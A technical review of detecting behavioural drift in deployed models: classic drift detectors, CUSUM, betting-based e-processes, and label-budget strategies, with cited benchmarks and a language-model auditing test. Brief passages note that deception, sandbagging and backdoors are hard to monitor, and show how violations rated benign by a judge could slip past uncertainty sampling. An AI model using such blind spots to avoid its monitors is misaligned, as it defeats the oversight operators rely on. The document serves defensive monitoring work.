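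DDM reacts well to sudden changes early in a stream, but a long quiet period slows it down. After 10,000 labels at a 1% violation rate, a doubled rate would take about 2,500 more labels to raise the overall average to the drift level. After 100,000 labels at 1%, it would take about 6,700, because the average includes many more old labels. The delay is worse for gradual changes, since the average absorbs them bit by bit.

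EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method of 2006, measures the distance between one error and the next. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM tracks p + 2σ, where p is the average distance and σ is its standard deviation, and records the highest value reached. It warns when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum and declares drift when it falls below 90%. They recommend EDDM over DDM for gradual changes of moderate speed and DDM for sudden ones, but they warn that noise easily causes false alarms in EDDM.

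EDDM is very noisy when violations are rare. At a 1% violation rate, the distances between violations average 100 labels, with a standard deviation of about 100. After 30 violations, the average distance still has a standard error of about 18%, so it often falls 10% below an earlier high by chance. EDDM might suit a service with frequent minor violations, but at the usual settings it is a poor trigger for a costly audit.

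DDM and EDDM both reset after an alarm. If a surge in errors lasts long enough to raise an alarm, the return to normal raises none and becomes the new baseline, so the next surge can raise another. Neither method keeps a record that would show the operator that the problem is the same as before.

### Detectors that compare two windows

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent observations that grows while the stream is stable. It splits the window at many points and compares the averages of the older and newer parts. If the averages at any split differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. Its main setting is a confidence level δ, with smaller values giving fewer false alarms. The operator doesn't have to choose a window length or specify what the change will look like.

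After a sudden change, ADWIN soon discards the old data. During a gradual change, both sides of any split contain labels from the old and new states, so the two averages are closer together. If an old state returns, ADWIN treats it as another change. It also reports improvements.

This flexibility requires more labels. The original version of ADWIN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much noise at a violation rate of 1% as at 50%. With δ = 0.002, it would need about 200,000 labels on each side of the split to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%. A common refinement uses the variance of the data, and after 10,000 labels at the old rate it needs about 5,600 at the new one. CUSUM needs far fewer because the operator specifies in advance which change to detect.

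KSWIN compares whole distributions instead of averages. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) introduced it to monitor a model's inputs without labels. It takes the newest r observations in a sliding window and draws another r at random from the older part. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, and KSWIN declares a change if the gap exceeds √(−ln α / r). Raab and colleagues use r = 30 because larger samples make the test too sensitive on an endless stream, and a strict significance level, α = 0.0001, because the test runs so often.

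With these settings, the gap must exceed 0.55. For yes-or-no labels, that means at least 17 violations among the newest 30 outputs when the older sample has none, so KSWIN would almost never detect a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2%. It works better on a score with many possible values, such as a small judge model's rating from 0 to 100, where it can detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same.

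A sudden shift in such a score quickly fills the newest 30 places, but a slow one can enter the older sample before the gap is large enough to detect. Raab and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also miss recurring change. If the stream alternates between two states, the random draw may contain the same mixture as the newest observations, so the test detects no difference. They also assume that whenever the right answers change, the inputs change too. That assumption fails if a health authority revises a safe dose and users keep asking the same question.

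### What the benchmarks found

Real streams rarely come with a record of when they changed, so researchers often test detectors on artificial data. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, put artificial changes into real data instead. They shuffled seven datasets of about 8,600 to 100,000 items to remove any existing changes, then introduced one change into each at a random point between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change, with sudden and gradual versions. An alarm counted as correct if it came during a gradual transition or within a fixed number of items after the change was complete, which ranged from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

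Most of the detectors tracked the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a classifier that learns as data arrive. To keep the comparison fair, Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh.

The change most relevant to an audit is the label swap, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answer for one class changes. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of changes the detector caught, and F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

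| Detector | F1, sudden swap | Recall, gradual swap | Precision, gradual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, did best overall, but even they were wrong about three times out of four on gradual swaps. GMA, a moving-average chart, caught every change because it raised alarms almost constantly. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, scored 0.98 when a sudden change scrambled the input features and zero when only the labels changed. This is good evidence that an operator needs labels to detect changes in the correct answers.

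If every alarm led to a $450,000 audit, a precision of 0.23 would mean nearly $2 million in audits for each correct alarm, and DDM's 0.06 would mean $7.5 million. An operator would choose stricter settings, because F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight. The test was harder than monitoring a fixed model in that the classifier kept learning, so the errors that revealed a change began to fade as it adapted. But it was also easier, because every label was free and arrived immediately.

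Moustakides's theorem doesn't apply to the software version of CUSUM, whose settings include a tolerance and a threshold but not two known distributions, so CUSUM's poor score doesn't contradict it. Cerqueira and colleagues also searched only thresholds of 50 and above. In the illustrative service, with a tolerance of half a percentage point, W would gain about 0.005 per label and take at least 10,000 labels to reach 50. Those settings suit classifiers that make mistakes often, but they would make detection very slow on a stream of rare violations.

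A second benchmark suggests that rankings of this kind can change with the classifier being monitored. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual changes and varied only the classifier whose errors they tracked. With a naive Bayes classifier, DDM's false alarms came about 238,000 items apart, and it had the best overall score. With a Hoeffding tree, DDM's false alarms came about 1,400 items apart, and it had the worst score, while CUSUM had the best.

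The main comparison covers ten detectors, 16 datasets and nine configurations of a simple, reproducible classifier, with every detector at its default settings. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but reacted slowly.

Page–Hinkley was competitive overall in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark, but Cerqueira and colleagues found it among the worst detectors in theirs, whatever its settings, and suspected "fundamental limitations". Their own results cast doubt on that explanation, because on one dataset Page–Hinkley's F1 was 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree but 0.78 with a boosted ensemble of classifiers, level with STEPD. The pattern of errors seems to matter about as much as the choice of detector. An operator would learn more by replaying the service's own past labels with simulated changes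 than by choosing the detector that won a benchmark.

### A CUSUM monitor for language-model providers

CUSUM is already used on language models. Many companies host the same openly available models, and He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* that the results can differ widely. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B ranged from 56% to 96% across 11 providers. A provider's quality can also drop without notice. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, the cheapest acceptable provider had changed in 4 of 17 cases, once because of a drop in quality.

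The FACET system sends requests to a trusted, more expensive provider until it has enough evidence to certify a cheaper one for the task. It then uses the cheapest certified provider. Once a provider is certified, a CUSUM monitor tracks whether its answers are right or wrong. The old rate is the provider's accuracy at certification. The new rate is normally ten percentage points lower, but it is set two points below the minimum acceptable accuracy if that is lower still. The threshold is log(100), about 4.6.

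Suppose a provider had 96% accuracy at certification, so the monitor tests for a fall to 86%. Each wrong answer adds 1.25 to the CUSUM sum, and each right answer subtracts 0.11. The delay formula gives about 57 answers to detect a fall to 86% and about ten to detect a fall to 56%. Simulations by He and colleagues confirmed that the delay grows in proportion to one over the divergence. For small drops, halving the drop therefore makes the delay about four times as long.

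A threshold of 4.6 guarantees only 100 answers between false alarms, although the real interval is longer. FACET can tolerate this because an alarm only makes FACET automatically stop using the provider until the provider passes new tests. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on drift detection addresses whether a change has occurred but not what to do next. When the next step is an audit that costs $450,000, the threshold has to be much higher, or a cheaper check has to come first.

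He and colleagues also compared a fixed testing schedule with and without the monitor, by replaying recorded answers from one model on one task. A simulated router tested all providers every 400 requests and used the cheapest one that passed. When a provider got worse between tests, 17.3% of requests went to a provider below the acceptable standard. Adding the CUSUM monitor cut this to 0.45% and raised total costs by about a quarter. This is direct but narrow evidence for monitoring between scheduled tests.

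The gain depended on whether the change was sudden or gradual and on what share of answers had labels. In separate simulations of the detector, 1.3% of requests were below standard with sudden drops, about the same as for the best rival method. With gradual declines, 5.3% were below standard, compared with 1.3% for the best rival. In a test of the whole system, cutting the share of labeled answers from 100% to 5% raised the share of requests below standard from 0.28% to 4.57%.

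He and colleagues then ran FACET on live traffic for 36 hours, with 12 providers and 538 requests. It moved most requests to a cheaper provider and cut the total cost, including testing, by 57%. Early versions rejected good providers after a few wrong answers, so He and colleagues raised the minimum number of labelled answers from 12 to 20 and added confidence intervals to the test. No provider's quality collapsed during the run, so the CUSUM monitor had no real drop to detect.

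## How can a monitor be checked constantly without constant false alarms?

An operator who runs an ordinary significance test on newly labeled samples every day will eventually get a false alarm. At the 5% level, each day on which nothing has changed still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of getting through n such days without one is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 days, 21% after 30 days and 1% after 90 days.

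Pooling all the labels so far and rerunning the test each day only slows the buildup of false alarms. Successive tests share most of their data, but ten tests on a growing sample of normally distributed measurements still raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with a standard confidence bound built to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they rechecked it as data came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%.

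The operator could give each check a share of the error budget, such as half to the first, a quarter to the second, and half as much again to each later one. With a 5% budget, the tenth check would get only about 0.005%, so almost nothing would set off an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried shares that shrink more slowly, but these still lost sensitivity because they don't account for how much the tests overlap.

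### Testing by betting

A better method treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the violation rate is higher than the operator accepts. After each label, the wealth becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(zₜ − ε))

Here zₜ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean output, ε is the accepted rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may change λ at any time, based only on earlier labels, but must keep it between 0 and 1/ε so that the wealth can't go negative.

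In the example service, ε is 1%. With λ = 1.01, a violation doubles the gambler's wealth and a clean output shrinks it by about 1%. If the true violation rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. The logarithms of the two multipliers are +0.693 and −0.0102, the same amounts that CUSUM adds and subtracts when it is set to detect a doubling of the violation rate.

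The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-process as a running quantity that never goes below zero and whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong, whatever rule decides when to stop and look. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can climb:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching 20 and end with more than 1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

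This guarantee holds under weaker conditions than the classical CUSUM results. The labels need not be independent, and the violation rate can vary, as long as the chance of a violation, given everything seen so far, never exceeds ε. If the rate doubles to 2% on the first day, the wealth reaches 20 after about 765 labels, or eight days.

The threshold 1/α is safe only if the game is fair. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) bets on whether an AI agent will fail at its task, using scores that another model gives to each step. It has to estimate the payoffs from data, so instead of using 1/α, it sets the threshold from the highest wealth reached in each of a sample of successful runs. For a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, this takes at least 59 successful runs.

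### Catching a late change

A monitor that relies on a single bet is slow to detect a late change, because the bet must first recover everything it lost while the rate was normal. A running total of evidence that never restarts has the same problem.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet, with a fresh unit of money, at every label. All the bets run side by side, and the e-detector is their total wealth. If Lₙ is the multiplier for label n, the total follows a one-line update:

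Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0

A bet that starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover. Adding up the money from all the bets gives a general form of an older detector called Shiryaev–Roberts, while using only the bet with the most money gives CUSUM.

With the extra money, the guarantee becomes a minimum average number of labels before a false alarm. After n labels, the gambler has put in n units, and in a fair game the total is worth n on average. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10,000, that minimum is therefore 10,000 labels. False alarms will still occur, but the operator gets this guarantee without running simulations.

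Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over CUSUM when the operator can't calibrate a threshold, because at the same threshold the sum always raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM does. In the illustrative service, the sum's average run length at a threshold of 10,000 is between 10,000 and about 20,000 labels, because a single violation can at most double the total. CUSUM's average run length at the equivalent threshold is about 4 million labels.

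An operator who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime can instead split one unit of money among bets that start at each possible time. Ville's inequality then applies to their total. Because later bets start with less money, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes do no harm, and an operator who pays $450,000 for each audit doesn't want an alarm for every one. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. The loss could be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Their procedure has three steps:

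1. Before deployment, use a labelled sample to compute an upper bound on the original risk.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid however often anyone checks it.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits in a random direction was consistently harmful, though it looks like the mildest distortion to a human eye. Judging by the inputs alone would therefore have ranked the distortions wrongly. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

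The method needs labels, although they may arrive late, and a precise estimate of the violation rate at the last audit. If that audit found 20 violations in 2,000 random outputs, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.5%. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm responds only to rates above 2%, so a doubling from 1% to 2% would count as harmless. Labelling 20,000 outputs at the audit would lower that threshold to about 1.65%.

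When the risk drifts over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses that average. A long period of low risk makes the average slow to reflect a later increase. If a service's risk is 1% for its first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 2%, the average takes another 10,000 labels to reach 1.5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the same harmful-shift problem as change detection, with a delay that shrinks as the harm grows.

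*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the current risk instead of the average. It uses the betting formula above, with ε as a fixed limit and the size of the bet depending on recent losses. In one experiment, an image classifier received a growing share of unfamiliar pictures. A tracker that compared the running average with the limit followed the true risk closely but raised many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm limit but took longer to react.

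Timans and colleagues' bet can still be slow to detect late changes, since the worst-case delay in their formula grows with the time before the change. Basing the bet on a sliding window of recent losses shortens the delay, but they warn that it can also cause more false alarms. Two of their experiments used windows of 50 items. At a violation rate of 1%, 50 labels contain an average of 0.5 violations, so a monitor for rare harms would need a much longer window.

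*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring system that also tries to find out what has changed. For each new item, the system ranks the model's error among earlier errors and bets on the rank. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so making money on these bets indicates a change. When the mix of inputs shifts mildly, WATCH avoids an alarm by reweighting the earlier items to resemble the new ones. It also places separate bets on the inputs alone. If both sets of bets win, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. If only the bets on the ranks win, the likely cause is concept drift or, for a deployed language model, an update by its developer.

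On three tabular datasets, with a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm, WATCH detected concept drift after 116 to 190 items on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. A revised version of the WATCH paper adds an assumption that was missing from its original theorem. Without that assumption, the ranks can depend on one another. Prinster and colleagues note that the setting they tested meets the assumption.

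Part of this speed comes from responding to any change in the pattern of errors, including harmless ones. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, studied a question-answering service that returns a set of candidate answers. A miss is a set that doesn't contain the right answer. They changed the service's internal scores in three ways, none of which affected the misses. A standard rank-based bet, without WATCH's reweighting, raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, while a bet on the misses raised one in 0.3% of runs.

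### Keeping the guarantee through updates

Every planned update brings back the repeated-testing problem, because the new version needs its own baseline. If an operator certifies each of 100 versions with a 5% chance of error, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Dubey and Huo instead split one error budget across all the certificates, which keeps that chance below 5%. They then run a single bet through every update without resetting it. The total chance of a false alarm is at most the certificate budget plus the betting budget, however many updates there are.

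The new baseline must come from fresh labels on the new model. When Dubey and Huo replaced a model with a smaller one and recalibrated, it missed 8.9% of answers, within the 10% target. When they kept the threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, it missed 15.4%.

They also replayed recorded answers from Qwen2.5, a small open model, and changed the subject of the questions partway through. The monitor raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. Many of the harmful changes were large, and every question had a label. Each run lasted 5,000 questions, which would take 50 days to label at 100 a day.

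### A test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting directly to the question of whether a model still behaves like the version that passed its audit. Their test compares a baseline model with the current one:

1. Send the same prompt to both models.
2. Score both outputs for the behaviour of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
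3. Pass both scores through a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, and multiply the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.
4. Declare a change if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise retrain φ on all the scores so far and take the next prompt.

The network learns which scores are more common in one model than in the other. If the models behave alike, φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero. The network's outputs stay strictly between −½ and ½, which keeps the wealth positive.

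In this test, ε is the tolerated distance between the two models. Richter and colleagues measure this distance as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Even a tolerance as small as ε = 0.0038 divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts.

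In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and looked for any change in toxicity. They removed the safety training from three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe responses, which gave ten altered checkpoints for each model. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the models' replies to a public set of prompts. Each test ran at α = 0.05 with up to 2,000 prompts and was repeated 48 times per checkpoint. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered checkpoints, often a few hundred.

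To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test's false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models, with a worst result of 4.2%. A conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, rerun after every batch of prompts, reached 8.3% for two of the models. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so 4.2% is one false alarm and 8.3% is two. This comparison is therefore much weaker support for the betting test than the theory is.

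In another experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and translation, and its toxicity rose each time. They set the tolerance, ε, to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings, such as the randomness of the replies. At that tolerance, the test caught all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. The detection rate fell as ε approached a version's estimated distance from the original.

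Choosing ε is harder than these results suggest. It doesn't translate directly into a number of extra violations, and for some checkpoints the estimated distance kept growing until Richter and colleagues had used the entire prompt set. The test also responds to improvements. When they compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, the test detected a change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

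### What an auditor would need

The algorithm sends every new prompt to the baseline model, so the auditor must still be able to run the version that passed the audit. A developer can keep a copy, but a regulator who has only API access may lose access to that version at the next update, especially if the developer releases the new version under the same name, as DeepSeek did through ten releases.

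The regulator could instead save the certified model's replies to several thousand secret prompts at the time of the audit, which would be enough for one long test. But if it started a new test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach about 46%, so the tests would have to share an error budget.

The auditor also needs a way to score the behaviour automatically. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open problem for deception and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on rare trigger inputs.

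Detecting rare violations would take many more prompts than detecting toxicity did, because the toxicity prompts often drew out the behaviour and the scores had many possible values. With yes-or-no labels and a rise from 1% to 2%, even the best possible bet would need about 1,740 prompts to reach a wealth of 20, and the oracle would have to label both models' replies. A bet against a known 1% baseline needs 765 labels, because the baseline doesn't have to be measured again during the test.

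### Speed compared with a tuned CUSUM

Dubey and Huo compared their bet with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts on simulated streams in which the miss rate started at 10% and rose at query 2,000. They gave the two classical detectors a large advantage by configuring them with the new miss rate, and set the detectors' thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 5,000 queries.

| | Bet | CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts |
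|---|---|---|
| Knows the new miss rate | No | Yes |
| Detects a rise to 12.3% by query 5,000 | 60% | 92–94% |
| Detects a rise to 14.6% or more by query 5,000 | 99% | 98–99% |
| False alarm within 20,000 queries | 3.6% | 19–27% |

In the last row, the thresholds stayed the same but the streams ran for 20,000 queries. The classical detectors far exceeded their 5% limit on false alarms. Most of the excess comes from the longer run, since a 5% risk in each of four periods of 5,000 queries compounds to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. An operator who knew the monitor would run for 20,000 queries could have set a higher threshold and accepted slower detection, but the bet doesn't require knowing the run length in advance.

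The betting method detected about as many large changes as detectors that were given the answer, but it did much worse on a small rise just above the accepted rate. In the WATCH experiments, the method with a lifetime guarantee took about 13% to 22% longer to detect a change than a version that guaranteed only an average run length of 20,000 items.

In the illustrative service, a CUSUM tuned to give one false alarm every 100 days detects a doubling in about a week. If each false alarm led to a $450,000 audit, false alarms would cost about $1.6 million a year. Retuning the CUSUM for a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year raises the delay to about 17 or 18 days. A betting test that splits one unit of wealth among 365 daily bets, and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, guarantees the same 5% limit. It takes about 20 days, by a rough calculation that sizes every bet for a doubling.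 Most of the extra delay comes from demanding fewer false alarms, and the betting test's guarantee adds only two or three days.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the violation rate stays at or below the accepted rate, ε. If ε is 1% and violations normally rise above that every weekend, the monitor can raise an alarm without any lasting change. To avoid this, the operator would have to set ε above the ordinary weekend rate, which makes a small lasting rise harder to detect.

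## Which outputs should a small labelling budget be spent on?

The detectors described so far use labels from a uniform random sample. In the illustrative service, about 99 of the 100 conversations that experts label each day are clean. But a small judge model could score all 10,000 of the day's conversations at little cost before the experts start labelling. The operator could then use those scores, or the labels collected so far, to decide what to label next.

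### Random and uncertain outputs

Uniform random sampling gives every output the same chance of being labelled. The share of violations in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in all traffic, wherever the violations occur, so the sample can be used directly in CUSUM or a betting test.

Uncertainty sampling sends the oracle the outputs that a model is least sure about. It comes from active learning, which aims to train a classifier with few labels, and a label adds little if the classifier already gets that item right. Monitoring has a different aim, and uncertainty sampling can miss violations that the model confidently misclassifies. Suppose the small judge gives each conversation a probability of being a violation, and the operator sends experts the 100 conversations closest to 50%. If attackers then find a new phrasing and the judge rates the resulting violations at 1%,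 these could double the service's violation rate without any of them reaching an expert.

Milder versions of the rule split the labels between outputs the judge flags and outputs it passes. Suppose the judge flags 500 conversations a day, of which 80 are violations, and misses another 20 violations among the 9,500 it passes. The table shows the results of splitting 100 labels in different ways. The last two columns are for cases where the violation rate doubles and all the new violations fall in one group.

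| Labels on flagged / passed outputs | Standard error of one day's estimated rate (percentage points) | Extra violations found per day, change among flagged | Extra violations found per day, change among passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 95 (same shares as the traffic) | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 18 / 82 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 0.86 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0.74 |
| 99 / 1 | 4.4 | 20 | 0.01 |

The 30/70 split gives the most precise estimate of the current rate. Although this judge catches 80% of violations, most labels should still go to outputs it passed, because there are so many of them. The 99/1 split finds the most violations, but it would take about 95 days to find one example of a new kind of violation that the judge misses.

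When outputs have unequal chances of being labelled, the operator has to divide each label by that output's chance to keep the estimate unbiased. A violation that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled counts as 1,000 violations, so on a day with 10,000 outputs, finding one adds ten percentage points to the estimated violation rate. Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being labelled.

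*Active Learning with Drifting Streaming Data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) proposes several rules that give confident predictions some chance of being labelled. All of them stop requesting labels when recent labelling reaches the budget. One rule requests a label when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. It lowers the threshold slightly after each request and raises it after each item it skips, which spreads the labels over time. A randomised version multiplies the threshold by a random number near 1 for each item, so that confident predictions are sometimes labelled too. A third rule splits the stream in two, choosing items to label at random in one part and by uncertainty in the other. The classifier learns from both parts, but the drift detector uses only the random part. This rule suits audits best because the detector's false-alarm rate does not depend on how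 well the classifier judges its own uncertainty.

### Labelling in bursts

An operator can also vary the number of labels over time. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modified CUSUM so that it pauses when the evidence for a change is low. Their detector, DE-CuSum, works as follows:

1. Start with W = 0. While W is zero or more, label the next output and add its log-likelihood ratio to W, as in CUSUM.
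2. If W drops below zero, keep the negative value instead of resetting it, and stop labelling.
3. Add a small fixed amount μ to W for every output skipped. When W gets back to zero, resume labelling.
4. Raise an alarm when W passes the threshold.

The further W falls below zero, the longer the pause. An operator who wants a limit on the pause can set a floor under W. Without a floor, the share of outputs that DE-CuSum labels before any change is about

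μ / (μ + D(f₀‖f₁))

Here D(f₀‖f₁) is the average evidence against a change that one label provides while nothing has changed. For a doubling of the violation rate from 1% to 2%, it is about 0.0031, so a 1% budget requires μ ≈ 0.00003. After one clean output, DE-CuSum then skips about 320 conversations, or 46 minutes of traffic, so in quiet periods it makes about 31 spot checks a day. Roughly every three days, a spot check finds a violation, and the detector labels every conversation until W drops below zero again, which takes about 220 labels on average. Together, the spot checks and these runs of continuous labelling average 100 labels a day over time.

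With the alarm threshold of 3.3 used earlier, DE-CuSum and ordinary CUSUM on a 1% random sample both average 100 days between false alarms, and both need about 670 labels to detect the doubling. But after the change, DE-CuSum collects most of these labels in bursts from consecutive conversations. By a rough calculation, this cuts the detection delay from about a week to about three days.

However, the operator must be able to get labels on demand. The budget in DE-CuSum applies only to the period before a change, and a burst can use several hundred labels within hours. Experts who can label only 100 conversations a day would take a week to get through 670, so a strong judge model is a better source of labels for this method.

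Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum's detection delay is at most a constant longer than that of CUSUM run on every observation, however rare the operator wants false alarms to be. In their simulations, the mean of a noisy signal rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Labelling half the observations added little delay, and labelling a quarter added about six time steps. At the half budget, DE-CuSum did considerably better than skipping observations by coin toss. The formula for the share of observations used was accurate only at high thresholds. For a predicted share of 26%, the simulated share was 24.8% at a threshold of 6 and 16% at a threshold of 1.

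*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports a similar saving for an earlier version that assumes a known probability of change at each step. That version's detection delay stayed within 10% of the delay with full sampling when it used less than half the observations. If the operator doesn't know the new violation rate, the method in *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) sets the pauses for the hardest change to detect and estimates the new rate from the data.

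### Screening before labelling

DE-CuSum learns nothing from the outputs it skips. Request-and-reverify uses all of them, by looking for a change in unlabelled data and buying labels only to check a suspicion. Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, built two versions. Their better one, HHT-CU, monitors a classifier's uncertainty:

1. For each input, measure how far the classifier's predicted probabilities are from complete certainty.
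2. Compare the average so far with an earlier low point, and suspect a change if it has risen by more than chance would explain.
3. Request labels for a window of N items before the suspected change and N items after it.
4. Train a classifier on the older window and test it on the newer one, then do the reverse. Confirm the change if either classifier makes many more errors than classifiers that use a shuffled mixture of the two windows. Otherwise, discard the suspicion and restart.

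The other version, HHT-AG, screens each input feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then uses labels to test whether the joint distribution of that feature and the label has changed.

The second stage uses labels to rule out false alarms, so it can't recover a change that the first stage missed. Yu and colleagues tested the methods on eight artificial streams with four sudden changes each. On seven streams, HHT-CU labelled between 13% and 35% of the items and often matched or beat DDM, which used every label. On the eighth, the correct answers changed while the distribution of inputs stayed the same. Both versions of request-and-reverify requested no labels and detected none of the changes, while DDM had a precision and recall of 0.94.

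Results on real data were also uneven. In this table, USENET1 contains newsgroup messages and Posture contains readings from body sensors:

| Stream | Detector | Items labelled | Recall | Average delay (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENET1 | HHT-CU | 31% | 1.00 | 13 |
| USENET1 | HHT-AG | 0% | 0 | None found |
| USENET1 | DDM | 100% | 0.75 | 18 |
| Posture | HHT-CU | 15% | 1.00 | 2,422 |
| Posture | HHT-AG | 18% | 1.00 | 406 |
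| Posture | DDM | 100% | 0.75 | 3,319 |

A screen that misses a change requests no labels, and its records look the same as those of a stable service. An operator who looked only at the number of labels used would therefore think that HHT-AG had done very well on USENET1. Google's steps for new model versions carry a similar risk.

The label shares in these experiments are far above the illustrative service's 1% budget. They would be lower on a service that rarely changes, because the method uses no labels between suspected changes. The operator would still need enough labels in reserve for each suspected change to train and test classifiers on both windows.

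### Regular batches with a flexible pause

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) is designed to benefit from screening without depending on it. It tracks a model's accuracy by labelling batches of items on a regular schedule, and pauses labelling after each batch. It also records an anomaly signal from the inputs or the model's confidence scores. After each batch, it pairs the change in the signal with the change in measured accuracy and fits a straight line to all the pairs so far. When a pause is due to end, it uses the line and the latest labels to estimate whether accuracy could have moved by more than the operator's tolerance, and extends the pause if that is unlikely. If the signal has predicted accuracy poorly, the pause ends on schedule, and the method works like periodic sampling.

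Ginart and colleagues analysed the worst case under gradual drift, where the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes by at most Δ from one item to the next. They studied how the cost of labels plus the error in the accuracy estimate changes as Δ shrinks. For periodic sampling and MLDemon, the worst-case total shrinks in proportion to Δ^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. For request-and-reverify, it doesn't shrink at all, because a bad anomaly signal can miss any amount of accumulated drift.

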